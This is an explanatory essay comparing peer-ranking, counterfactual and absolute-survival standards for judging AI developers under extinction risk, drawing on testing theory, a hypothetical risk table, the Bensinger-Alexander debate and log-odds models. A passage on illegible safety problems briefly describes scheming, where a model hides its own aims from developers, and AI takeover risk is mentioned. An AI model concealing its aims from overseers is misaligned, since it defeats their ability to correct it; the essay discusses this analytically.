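# Should decisions under existential risk be judged by comparison or by an absolute standard of survival?

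## What are the possible standards, and what do they judge?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and badly designed artificial intelligence (AI). People who try to prevent such a catastrophe have to judge plans, companies and one another. They can ask whether someone does better than others, or better than what would have happened anyway. Or they can ask whether what someone does is enough for humanity to survive. An organisation can do better than others and still not do enough, which is roughly what critics say of the more cautious frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models).

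The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) counted a risk as existential if the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) split these risks into four classes. Humanity might die out early. It might survive but never bring its technology to maturity, or reach maturity and realise only a small part of the value then possible, or start well and later ruin its prospects permanently. Some of these classes depend on a view about what is valuable, and critics have challenged the definition there. *Democratising Risk* calls Bostrom's versions techno-utopian, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it unclear what the concept means, for instance whether the loss is one of expected value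 or of potential. The choice between standards does not depend on these disputes, because the cases below concern extinction, which one can define without a theory of the good future.

### Three standards

Peer comparison means judging an agent by how it ranks among others in the same position. It is colloquially called "grading on a curve", a phrase critics of AI companies use as an accusation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a reputation for taking safety seriously. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes much of that reputation to observers who are "grading on a curve". It argues that in most other industries, nobody would praise a company for restraint if its own chief executive admitted that it was endangering billions of lives. The writers Rob Bensinger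 and Scott Alexander disagree on the related question of how safety advocates should judge one another.

Counterfactual comparison judges an act against what would have happened without it, rather than against what peers do. This requires a baseline for measuring better and worse, and the real disagreement is often about which baseline to use. A company that joins a race and makes it a little safer has done good relative to the same race without it, but may have done harm relative to a world in which nobody raced.

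An absolute standard is a fixed threshold, such as a maximum acceptable probability of extinction. It does not depend on what others do, so everyone could meet it, or no one could.

Psychologists who study tests have argued about rankings and fixed bars for decades. In *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for the educators' association ASCD, the testing specialist James Popham recounts how Robert Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews during the Second World War. Glaser compared each trainee's score with those of earlier trainees, placing it at the 98th percentile, say, or the 30th. This worked well for filling a limited number of places with the best applicants. After the war Glaser took up programmed instruction, teaching material that its makers revised until nearly every student had learned what it taught. Ranking no longer worked, because when almost everyone's score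 is close to perfect, a percentile means very little and hides the interesting fact that the students can do the work.

In 1963 Glaser proposed a different way to read a score. A criterion-referenced score shows which tasks a student can perform, "independent of reference to the performance of others", while a norm-referenced score shows the student's place in a group. Popham's example is a spelling test on 250 hard words. The criterion-referenced reading is that a student who spells 90% of them correctly has mastered 90% of the material. The same student may stand at the 78th percentile or the 30th, depending on how the other students did. Popham argues in an article for ASCD that the two labels apply only to interpretations, never to the test itself. Similarly, a single set of facts about a company's safeguards will support both a ranking and a pass-or-fail judgement, and people who argue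 about the company may be reading the same facts in different ways.

A pilot's licence is an everyday example of an absolute standard. Under the US federal rule, eCFR's *§ 61.43 Practical tests*, an applicant who fails any one area of operation fails the practical test. The official standards for private pilots, in the copy that Gleim Aviation publishes, require the applicant to stay within 100 feet of the correct altitude in the traffic pattern around an airport and within 10 knots of the correct airspeed. Someone who strays by 300 feet misses the standard, even if everyone else that week strayed by 500. Ranking the applicants would help a flying club award a single scholarship, but it would not help the passengers. By counterfactual comparison, an instructor who has reduced a pupil's error from 500 feet to 300 deserves credit, but the pupil should still not have a licence.

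Fixed standards also have problems. Glaser's "criterion" was mainly a range of tasks, from no skill to perfect performance, and later writers turned it into a pass mark. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, finds both ideas in Glaser's 1963 article, so the confusion was partly Glaser's doing. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, argued that any choice of pass mark is arbitrary. Glass's most striking evidence is an experiment in which eight judges set the pass mark for one professional examination twice, using two published methods. One method put the pass mark at 69% of the questions and the other at 46%. Glass roughly estimated that 7% of candidates would pass at the higher mark and 63% at the lower.

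Some standards that sound absolute are actually comparisons with other people. Arizona required future school-leavers to read at a level of "9.0 grade-equivalent units", and Glass pointed out that 9.0 is the median score of ninth-graders in September.

Both troubles reappear with extinction risk. A limit of 1% is hard to defend against someone who prefers 0.5% or 2%, and a safety requirement copied from common practice in an industry is still a comparison with peers. But Glass granted that one can recognise the absence of a skill without knowing where competence begins. Likewise, a risk can be far higher than anything people would accept, even if nobody can justify an exact limit.

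### An invented case

Suppose several companies are developing a dangerous technology, and one is more cautious than the rest. If it stays out, the total risk of extinction is 20%. If it takes part carefully, the risk falls to 15%, perhaps because the others copy some of its safeguards. If it takes part carelessly, it only adds to the race, and the risk rises to 25%. If all developers stop together, the risk is 2%. The public will accept a risk of at most 1%. These figures are hypothetical, chosen to show how the standards differ.

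| What the developers do | Total risk of extinction | Change from the cautious developer staying out | Multiple of the public's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cautious developer stays out | 20% | none | 20 |
| It takes part carefully | 15% | 5 points lower | 15 |
| It takes part carelessly | 25% | 5 points higher | 25 |
| All developers stop together | 2% | 18 points lower | 2 |

An admirer and a critic of the developer that takes part carefully can agree on every number in the table. The developer ranks first among its peers because its safeguards are better than theirs. It also lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, which means some 400 million fewer deaths in expectation, given that about eight billion people are alive. That is an enormous good by any ordinary measure. But the remaining risk is still 15 times the limit, or 1.2 billion deaths in expectation.

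Absolute risk is the total probability of catastrophe from all the sources under discussion, here 15%. Marginal risk is how much a product or act changes that probability relative to a stated baseline, here a reduction of 5 percentage points.

The two comparative standards can also give different results. If the developer takes part carelessly but its rivals are even more careless, it still ranks first among them. Yet its entry may have raised the risk from 20% to 25%, in which case it has made things worse than if it had stayed out.

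The result of a comparison also depends on the baseline. Careful participation, with a 15% risk, is 5 points better than the 20% baseline but 13 points worse than the 2% that a joint stop would leave. No single developer can bring about a joint stop, which is a fair reason for a developer to measure from 20% when deciding what to do. This reason is much weaker for a government, or a group of governments, that might be able to impose the stop.

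The public's limit rules out every row of the table, including the joint stop. If it is used only as a pass mark, it gives no reason to prefer a risk of 2% to one of 25%. Anyone who accepts the limit and still wants the joint stop, as most who accept it surely do, is already relying on a comparison.

### Outcomes, options, policies and persons

Part of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what people are judging. They may be judging an outcome, which is what happens in the end, or an option, which is an act open to someone at a given moment that makes some outcomes more likely and others less. People also judge policies, which are rules that someone follows over many decisions or that many agents follow at once, and they judge people and organisations for their motives, honesty and skill.

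An absolute standard is the natural one for judging outcomes. Humanity either survives with its prospects intact or does not, and extinction would be just as much a failure even if earlier decisions had made it less likely.

Options are different, because someone who has to act must pick one. In 2013 Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. Under this rule, outcomes are judged by a fixed standard, but options are only compared with each other. The best option is the one with the highest probability of an OK outcome, however low that probability is. Maxipok favours taking part carefully, at 15%, for the cautious developer acting alone, and a halt for someone with the power to stop all the developers.

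A bar of zero risk could not govern options, because every option would fail it. Bostrom notes that nobody can eliminate existential risk completely. He makes a related point against maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since extinction is possible whatever anyone does, a follower of maximin should assume it is coming and enjoy the time left. A bar above zero does make sense for options when the decision is whether to permit them. A regulator, like a flight examiner, may refuse every applicant, so it does not need to know which one is best.

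A policy has to be judged by what happens when many developers follow it, which can't be determined from one developer's rank or its own contribution. A cautious developer can cite its 5 points to support the policy "Take part whenever you would be more careful than your rivals." But every developer may believe it is the careful one. If they all take part in good conscience for that reason, the 2% cannot be reached.

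A judgement of people can differ from a judgement of their plans. *Anthropic and Dario's Dream*, an essay critical of the company, describes Anthropic as honest and as trying to be an ethical laboratory, but also as "deeply mistaken" about the difficulty of its task and without a promising plan. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* offers a smaller example. It credits Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with saying clearly that there are dangers, "a step beyond what many corporate executives will do", but it also calls the more cautious companies "still reckless". These remarks are consistent because the first compares Amodei with other executives, while the second judges the companies' actions by an absolute standard.

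### Why extinction makes the choice harder

With most dangers, a poor choice of standard does limited damage because people find out and correct it. If the bar for a pilot's licence is too low, people will learn this from accidents. An industry that can survive its accidents may even become safe without a fixed bar, so long as it improves each year. With extinction, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors", as Bostrom wrote in 2002, so trial and error is unworkable. Steady improvement loses much of its usual justification if the first failure can come before the improvement has gone far enough.

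For ordinary risks, insurance and damages let people live with one another's dangerous activities without agreeing on an acceptable level of risk, because whoever causes the harm pays for it. Extinction would leave no one to compensate. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since nobody could collect the winnings, and nobody could collect damages either. Any protection against the careful developer's 15% risk therefore has to come before the event, as a limit on the risk or a right to refuse it.

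Finally, there is no record of past cases to use in setting a standard or checking whether anyone has met it. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, which is decent evidence that they are unlikely to end it within the next hundred. But we have, in Bostrom's words, "no track record of surviving" the new technological risks. For a few dangers, such as asteroids, smaller events provide some evidence about larger ones, but for most we have only analysis, which can be wrong. Suppose a study puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the study has a fatal flaw, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in ten. The overall risk is then about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the study's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. A developer may therefore appear to meet a very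 low limit only because nobody has yet found an error in its analysis.

Counterfactual comparison is limited by the same lack of evidence. In a real case the 20% and the 15% would both be guesses, and the gap between them could easily be smaller than the error in either. Peer comparison is the least affected and the easiest of the three standards to apply, because anyone can read what several companies have published about their safeguards and rank them. This probably explains much of its appeal, although it is also the standard least related to whether anyone survives.

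## What do safety advocates disagree about when they judge one another?

In spring 2026, Rob Bensinger and Scott Alexander, who both fear that AI could end humanity, argued in public about how much credit Anthropic deserves. Bensinger works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worried about AI for more than two decades and wants governments to halt the AI race, but he was writing for himself. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the more cautious AI companies have made a desperate situation less bad. The two disagree partly about facts and partly about which baseline to judge Anthropic against.

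### The first two posts

The argument began on X when somebody asked Bensinger what effective altruists had done badly on AI risk. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and effort, and its members have supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. Bensinger had estimated only about a 55% chance that the movement's effect on the risk was positive.

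He thought it obvious that effective altruists had been a major early source of money and talent for two of the leading AI companies. He also said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and a group around the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) play down their fears to look credible and gain influence for later, and that they set aside arguments about future dangers because no data yet force them to worry.

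Bensinger accused the same people of shifting the burden of proof to suit themselves. He said they expect sceptics to prove that the technical problem of making AI safe can't be solved, but expect optimists about an international agreement to slow down to prove that governments can manage one. He wrote that engineers put the burden on the builder, and that no mature engineering discipline accepts "you can't prove this is going to kill a ton of people" as an argument.

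This first post already contains a counterfactual comparison. Bensinger is normally a little reluctant to blame someone for worsening the race, since somebody else might have done the same. He thought this excuse weaker for effective altruists, and he called the movement's habits "potentially worse than replacement". He reasoned that ordinary scientists in their place would probably have stated their worries more plainly, and that ordinary officials would have been readier to ban something frightening.

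Alexander replied that most of this was untrue. He quoted Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Karnofsky put the chance of doom at 50% and said that if everyone thought as he does, "we would probably just pause AI development". Amodei gave a 25% chance that "things go really, really badly" and wished for another five to ten years. He says he can't slow down because geopolitical rivals are building the same technology, but that he and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could reach an agreement if China could not buy the chips. Neither Karnofsky nor Amodei has said that every strategy except a pause is hopeless, and Alexander says this is because they don't believe it.

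He also thought that MIRI was in a poor position to complain. By his account, it had introduced DeepMind to its funders, drawn Sam Altman and Elon Musk into AI, and got Silicon Valley excited about superintelligence. Bensinger calls this a myth and doubts that MIRI sped anything up by much.

Alexander spends most of his case describing the world he thinks MIRI's advice would have produced. In that world, Anthropic would never have existed, and nobody who cared about safety would have joined an AI company. The race would be between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, and none of them would do more for safety than stop its models from saying bad words. No head of a leading company would be begging policymakers to take the danger seriously, and the researcher Jan Leike would not have much computing power for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

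In exchange, the world would have gained a couple of years, which Alexander considers pointless. He cares about the time between people recognizing the danger and the danger arriving, and he thinks a delay would have pushed both back equally. This seems to be the weakest step in his argument, because it holds only if people recognize the danger mainly in response to the technology itself. If they also learn from books, open letters and the speeches of company heads, they would have more time to learn if the danger came later. Alexander himself counts Amodei's appeals to policymakers among the benefits of having Anthropic, so he presumably thinks people learn from such things.

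### Bensinger's answer

Bensinger answered by asking what standard Anthropic should be judged by. He agreed that it is "doing great" compared with an average company, which doesn't warn the public about its product unless the law requires it, and that it is more candid than OpenAI under Altman. But he holds that building something that endangers everyone is terribly wrong by default. He thinks a company would have to raise the loudest possible alarm and do dozens of other things to "even begin to justify it", and that Anthropic does not come close to doing so.

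Bensinger wants to judge Anthropic by its average statement, weighted by how visible the company tries to make it, and to ask whether that would be enough to inform someone who knew nothing about the danger. By this test, a frightening sentence that an admirer can dig up counts for very little. Amodei gave his 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" on a stage, because someone asked for it, and few outsiders would know what the phrase means. Anthropic's front page has no banner that warns the public in plain words and asks people to write to their representatives. Bensinger also quotes Amodei telling lawmakers about the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks", a strange description from someone who expects extremely powerful AI within years.

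Bensinger cites the early days of OpenAI as a precedent. When MIRI privately expressed doubts about the new company, people replied that it was crucial to support Altman and Musk because Hassabis was untrustworthy. Compared with a baseline of zero, OpenAI looked like amazing progress. It was a nonprofit, its leaders spoke openly about extinction, and it was short of cash, so a donor could buy seats on its board. Bensinger concludes that people around Open Philanthropy are bad at telling "this is marginally better than what the other guys are doing" from "this is good enough to actually succeed".

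If OpenAI turned out no safer than DeepMind, which Bensinger leaves open, one could conclude instead that its supporters misjudged the comparison and only needed a more accurate one. His conclusion fits the whole series of choices better. Supporters preferred OpenAI to DeepMind, and later Anthropic to OpenAI, and each time the preference was a reason to add another competitor to the race. They could have been right about each comparison without having to ask whether anyone would survive the race.

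Bensinger is using two fixed standards here. The first is candour, or whether a company warns people as loudly as its own beliefs require. The second is survival, or whether the company's plan will work. Bensinger says his complaint about candour does not depend on how likely Anthropic is to save the world. He is right, because someone who thinks Anthropic will probably build safe AI can still think it should tell the public much more about the chance that it won't.

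### Different starting points

| Measured against | Who does so | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An average company, which gives no warnings | Bensinger | Anthropic is much more candid |
| OpenAI under Altman | Bensinger | Anthropic is more candid |
| The scientists and officials who might have filled the same roles | Bensinger | Effective altruists are possibly worse |
| A world in which safety advocates had kept out of AI companies | Alexander | The actual world is much better |
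| What could begin to justify endangering everyone | Bensinger | Anthropic falls far short |

Only the first two rows are peer comparisons, and Bensinger supplies both to say they are beside the point. Alexander's main argument is counterfactual, since he asks what would have happened without Anthropic. So when Bensinger objects to praising Anthropic for being better than Altman, he is attacking a claim Alexander hardly relies on. But Alexander's argument that the world would be worse without Anthropic doesn't answer the charge about candour, because a company can improve the world while misleading people about the danger. Alexander's quotations from Amodei do address that charge, but they show only that Amodei has sometimes spoken plainly.

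The two do disagree about what would have happened without Anthropic. Bensinger thinks that Anthropic has made an agreement with China less likely by dismissing the idea early and loudly, and that its work on AI that improves AI may use up years of the remaining time. (He also accuses it of going back on its safety policy.) If he is right about the size of these effects, a world without Anthropic might well be safer.

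They also imagine different alternatives. Alexander imagines that only the people who worry about safety follow MIRI's advice, while everyone else keeps racing. MIRI wants governments to stop everyone. In the invented case above, the first alternative corresponds to the cautious developer staying out, at 20% risk, and the second to all developers stopping together, at 2%. Alexander doesn't think governments have ever competently banned anything as valuable and as far advanced as AI. Bensinger accepts that a ban would be hard but calls it "maybe doable". Agreeing on a standard would not settle this political disagreement.

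### A third view

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does applied alignment research, was the main objector to both posts. He thought Bensinger had merged groups of people who disagree with each other. In his view, the refusal to speculate about future dangers was a reasonable, if simplified, description of Anthropic's leaders. He thought it did not fit the people who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, who began thinking through superhuman AI in detail many years ago. He also considered the charge of a double standard about burdens of proof somewhat reasonable against Anthropic but false against the others. He had never felt any pressure from them to play down fears.

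Alexander described MIRI and some campaigners for a pause as sabotaging every strategy but their own. Shlegeris thought this was mistaken too. In his view, they attack other strategies because they sincerely, and perhaps foolishly, think those strategies are bad or the people behind them corrupt. MIRI also spends nearly all its effort on warning people about AI and arguing for a pause, work that Shlegeris generally favours.

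Bensinger called his original wording confusing and sloppy, and apologised for seeming to criticise everyone who had worked at Open Philanthropy. Alexander withdrew the claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists, and narrowed his complaint to a few individuals and the protest group PauseAI. But another participant still defended Bensinger's description as reasonably accurate for Anthropic's leaders, and guessed that about 55% of the movement's safety talent works at the company. If that guess is roughly right, it is hard to judge the movement and the company separately.

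Shlegeris also thinks that Amodei puts the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%, and finds that view indefensible. Alexander mostly agreed, but added that Amodei sees a fairly high risk of something like permanent dictatorship. The 25% may therefore be largely about people misusing AI. Two close observers had to work out which catastrophe Amodei meant, which gives some support to Bensinger's complaint that the phrase is uninformative.

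An earlier misunderstanding between Shlegeris and Bensinger over a book review shows how people confuse the standards. Bensinger had taken the reviewer to be broadly content with how things were going. Shlegeris understood the reviewer to put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5%, to consider this much too high, and to think the companies reckless given the stakes. According to Shlegeris, people at MIRI often hear "probably fine" as "guaranteed". "Probably fine" is a forecast, and a 95% chance of survival is consistent with it. Whether anyone should accept the other 5% depends on a limit for acceptable risk, and the reviewer evidently thought 5% was over it.

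### Many strategies at once

Alexander says he has no better plan than "a portfolio of all the different desperate hard strategies". Some people would campaign for a pause while others work inside AI companies or do technical research, hoping that one of these efforts succeeds. If five strategies each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. MIRI doesn't object to a portfolio in principle. One of its staff has described the institute's own plan as a massive long shot and said that humanity shouldn't rely on it alone.

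A strategy with a real chance of working may still not belong in the portfolio, because it can make other strategies less likely to succeed. Suppose that a campaign for a pause has a 10% chance of success. A careful company then joins the race with a 5% chance of making AI safe, but it halves the campaign's chance because governments now believe that someone responsible is handling the problem. The chance that at least one of the two succeeds is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%, slightly less than the campaign had alone. If the company's own chance were 10%, the total would be 14.5% and its entry would help.

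Alexander and Bensinger both argue this way. Alexander thinks that attacks from MIRI's side damage the work inside companies, and Bensinger thinks that Anthropic damages the campaign for a pause. Neither puts numbers on the damage, though the total depends on them. The comparison with investment also fails in one important respect, because an investor can lose only what they paid for a bad share, whereas a failed attempt to build safe superintelligence could also kill the people pursuing all the other strategies.

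Even successful safety work might do harm. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai separates legible problems, which company leaders and policymakers can easily understand, from illegible ones, which are obscure to them. Leaders are unlikely to release a model while a legible problem remains open, so solving it may only bring the release forward, with the illegible problems still unsolved. Dai therefore claims that work on highly legible problems has "low or even negative expected value".

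A former supporter of the portfolio used this argument against Alexander. The critic thought it safer to pause, to make the obscure problems easier to see, and to work on them directly. Another participant replied that the argument rules out very little, because it applies only to problems so obvious that companies would hold back a model over them, and most of the work Alexander has in mind concerns other problems. The main example was scheming, in which a model hides aims of its own from its developers. The participant did not expect companies to wait for a solution to scheming unless more evidence of it appeared, so solving it would only help. The critic answered that scheming may later become obvious enough to block releases, and a solution would then remove the block. Both are predicting how companies and governments will react to evidence they have not yet seen, and the value of the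 work depends on that reaction.

### Does criticism help the least careful?

Alexander worries that any support MIRI gets "will be spent knifing other safety advocates" while Altman builds powerful AI regardless. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Alexander (2022) imagined oil companies and environmental activists as one community whose members all go to the same parties, and wrote that AI safety worked this way at the time. The two biggest AI developers, DeepMind and OpenAI, also had two of the biggest safety teams.

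According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, he argued that criticism mostly discourages "the most friendly and careful" companies, so the reckless ones get there first. This is plausible, because a company that recruits people who worry about extinction loses staff and standing when others who share that worry condemn it, while a company that never cared about their opinion loses nothing.

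Bensinger asks how the harm is supposed to happen, and whether a key researcher at Anthropic would get depressed and stop working unless Bensinger helped present the company as the good guys. He also points out that Amodei began an essay by attacking the pessimists as "quasi-religious", and asks why this counts as cooperation while criticism of Amodei counts as betrayal. Neither Bensinger nor Alexander gives an example of criticism that held back a careful company to the benefit of a careless one, or of a careful company that was criticized without being held back.

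The worry has more force when the condemnation makes no distinctions. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* calls for denouncing everyone at the AI companies, including their safety staff, as "traitors to our species", and dismisses the safety work as performance. If people took this advice, a company would not improve its reputation by hiring safety staff or giving them power. A critic can avoid this problem by saying that a company is better than its rivals but still not good enough. Bensinger more or less does this, although his praise is brief and grudging.

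### Not enough by what measure?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make the complaint about "grading on a curve" in passing in *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*. Their main point there is that cutting corners often helps companies succeed. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's managers downplayed flaws in the 737 MAX, whose crashes killed 346 people, yet both companies are still huge.

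These examples are slightly awkward for the complaint about Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast Anthropic with companies in "a normal industry", but this only compares it with a different set of peers, and Volkswagen and Boeing belong to normal industries. Yudkowsky and Soares need the standard by which people condemned Volkswagen's cheating and Boeing's crashes. By that standard, Boeing could not have excused 346 deaths by showing that another manufacturer's aircraft had killed more people.

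Yudkowsky and Soares come closer than most critics to describing better conduct. They say that a company that feels forced to race because others are racing "should be begging world leaders to put an end to the suicide race". They also say that its chief executive should not compare AI to cars and aeroplanes before Congress while believing that it has a 10 to 25% chance of causing a civilisation-level catastrophe. An outsider can check whether a company meets both standards. But a company whose public statements met all their demands would still fail their test for building superintelligence, because they don't think any team using methods like today's can build it without catastrophe.

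On the forum LessWrong, a defender of the AI companies mentioned that Anthropic had created a team to stress-test its own alignment proposals. A critic called this "marginally good stuff" that was nowhere near enough. The defender answered that no matter how much good the companies do, "one can always call it marginal and not enough", because no objective benchmark exists.

This objection is fair, because if nothing a company could do would change the verdict, the company can't use it as guidance and outsiders can't check it. The critic replied that a demand isn't unreasonable just because people can always demand more. For example, a murderer who is asked to be less selfish can hardly object that people always ask for more.

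The critic then argued that, at a minimum, anyone getting rich by building machines they believe may kill everyone should publicly debate a serious opponent at least once, such as a Nobel laureate in the field who thinks they should stop. The debate should cover why they are doing it and whether it will turn out well. The defender thought it was enough for someone on the companies' side to answer the arguments, and added that executives already have the best possible incentive, since they and their families would die with everyone else. The critic doubted this, because high stakes also increase the temptation to rationalise.

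As the defender remarked, executives could hold the debate and then go back to what they were doing. A debate tests openness, and passing that test would not make anyone's AI safe. But once the critic had asked for a debate specifically, the two could argue about whether the demand was reasonable, which they could not do with "not enough".

To meet the objection, a critic must first say what they are judging, because Anthropic's candour, its technical plan and its decision to build at all may deserve different verdicts. The critic must then say what would be enough, in terms that another person could check. For candour, part of that standard could be a prominent, plainly worded warning on the company's front page. Nobody can check Bensinger's "dozens of other things" until he lists them.

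When judging the technical plan, a critic should say roughly how much extinction risk is tolerable and what evidence would show that a company is within that limit. A critic who gives no figure should argue that the actual risk is far above any plausible limit. Karnofsky's call for "a really strong safety case" also leaves the standard unclear, since he and Amodei might disagree completely about what makes a case strong.

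The critic should also say what a company that can't meet the standard ought to do. If the critic thinks it should stop, asking it for a larger safety team or a franker essay is misleading, because neither would change the verdict. Yudkowsky and Soares say clearly that every company fails the standard for now, so a company that disagrees knows it has to dispute their estimate of the danger.

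## If only survival counts, is a partial improvement worth anything?

If no AI company has a good enough plan, as MIRI believes, it is unclear what the companies' safety work is worth. Suppose a company doubles its safety team and its plan still isn't good enough for humanity to survive. Someone who cares only about survival might call the larger team worthless, since humanity dies either way. Someone else might answer that the larger team made survival more likely, because nobody knew how good the plan had to be. A small model shows when each view is right.

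Let q be the quality of the effort to make AI safe, from 0 to 100, and let T be the difficulty of the problem, meaning the lowest quality at which humanity survives. Everyone lives if q is at least T and dies otherwise, so the standard is absolute. But the people who have to act don't know T, so they have only a chance of survival, F(q), the probability that T is at most q. Raising q increases this chance by the probability that T lies between the old level and the new one.

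Suppose that q rises from 40 to 60. The gain depends on what people believe about T.

| Belief about T | Chance of survival at 40 | Chance of survival at 60 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| T is certainly 80 | 0% | 0% | none |
| T is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| T is 30 or 90, with equal chance | 50% | 50% | none |

If T is certainly 80, the rise achieves nothing, and neither would a further rise to 79. If T could be anywhere on the scale, the same rise saves 1.6 billion lives in expectation, although the plan may still fail. In the last row, the effort is already above the lower possible value of T and doesn't come near the higher one. Reaching 90 would add 50 points, but stopping at 60 adds nothing, so reaching 60 is valuable only if it helps someone reach 90. A trained research team probably would help, while a method that can never get beyond 60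 would not.

So concluding that an improvement is worthless because it is "not enough" requires a lot of confidence about T. If a critic is only 99% sure that 60 falls short, the improvement could still raise the chance of survival by up to one percentage point, or 80 million lives in expectation.

The model also keeps T fixed while people work, a doubtful assumption for AI. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". That description is consistent with the title if T is higher for more capable systems. Suppose that a company raises q from 40 to 60 and, more confident as a result, builds a system that is harder to control, for which T could be anywhere from 0 to 150. The chance of survival is then 60/150, or 40%, the same as before.

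*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models whether AI firms could slow down without being forced to. Its safety threshold is the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a steady rate. Firms that go beyond it risk a disaster that ends everyone's profits. Moving further above the threshold never lowers the risk, but each step adds no more risk than the one before. Going back one step therefore helps least when the firms are far above the threshold, and most when it brings them back to the threshold. Far above the threshold, the risk may even level off, so that a small retreat doesn't reduce it.

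### Counting in log-odds

Yudkowsky objects to thinking in percentage points for a different reason. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue he wrote in 2017, an investor wants a security expert to advise a company that is building trading drones and whose head doesn't take security seriously. The investor thinks that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. The expert agrees, but says that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. Advising a project with a 15% chance would be worth the trouble, since good advice might raise that to 30% or even 80%.

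The expert advises giving up on hopeless projects. This is sensible for a drone company, because an investor can fund another one, but humanity has no replacement. The stakes are also larger. The same fivefold improvement in the odds of human survival would add 0.0004 percentage points, or about 32,000 lives in expectation.

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post was partly an April Fool's joke, but Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, points out that Yudkowsky had said much the same on other days. Yudkowsky thought humanity was almost certain to lose, so "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". He suggested that people instead aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measured in log-odds of survival.

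If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, one unit, called a bit, is a doubling of the odds. A bit is worth very different amounts of probability depending on the starting point:

| Chance of survival before | After doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points | Lives in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 0.2% | 0.1 | 8 million |
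| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.3 billion |
| 99% | about 99.5% | 0.5 | 40 million |

The scale fits the model above if T follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. F(q) is then Yudkowsky's "logistic success curve", an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The log-odds of F(q) rise linearly with q, so each unit of effort adds the same number of bits at any starting point.

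Suppose that ten units of effort add one bit. An optimist thinks an effort of 40 gives a 50% chance of survival, and a pessimist thinks it gives 0.1%. If the effort rises to 60, both agree that this adds two bits, though the optimist's estimate rises by 30 percentage points, to 80%, and the pessimist's by only 0.3, to 0.4%. One reader of the post compared them to swimmers after a plane crash who disagree about the distance to the shore but can still agree on how far they have swum.

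Another reader rejected most of the post's factual claims but still liked the scale for this reason. Suppose a great success in alignment research lowers one person's estimate of the probability of doom from 99% to 98%, and another's from 20% to 10%. In percentage points, they seem to disagree tenfold about how important the success was. In log-odds, the gains are 1.0 and 1.2 bits, so most of the disagreement was about how likely doom was beforehand.

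When the risk of extinction is already low, improving the log-odds of survival by one bit roughly halves the remaining risk. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (Howes, 2021) models a disaster that causes extinction only if it begins, then grows to a global scale, and then kills everyone. The risk is the product of these three probabilities. If each is 10%, the risk is 0.1%, and halving any one of them halves the risk to 0.05%. That is a drop of only 0.05 percentage points, but it is proportionally as large as a reduction from 20% to 10%.

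The agreement between optimists and pessimists depends on the shape of the curve, though. For someone who believes that T is either 30 or 90, the rise from 40 to 60 is worth zero bits. For someone certain that T is 80, the odds at both levels are zero, so the log-odds are undefined. Log-odds suit people who think T could be almost anywhere, even if they think it is probably very high.

### Which measure should guide a choice?

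When the overall chances of survival are known, ranking options by probability or by log-odds gives the same order, because a higher probability always means higher log-odds. Bostrom's maxipok rule therefore picks the same option on either scale. The choice of scale can matter when someone averages log-odds over several possibilities or asks how much effort a gain deserves.

Soon after the post appeared, a reader pointed out a problem with averaging log-odds. An even gamble between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives 0.55% overall, so it is better than a guaranteed 0.5% chance. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, which makes it look worse. A person who maximised average log-odds would also prefer not to learn how the gamble turned out. Learning the result would change the chance from 0.55% to either 0.1% or 1%, which lowers the average log-odds even though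 the average chance of survival is still 0.55%.

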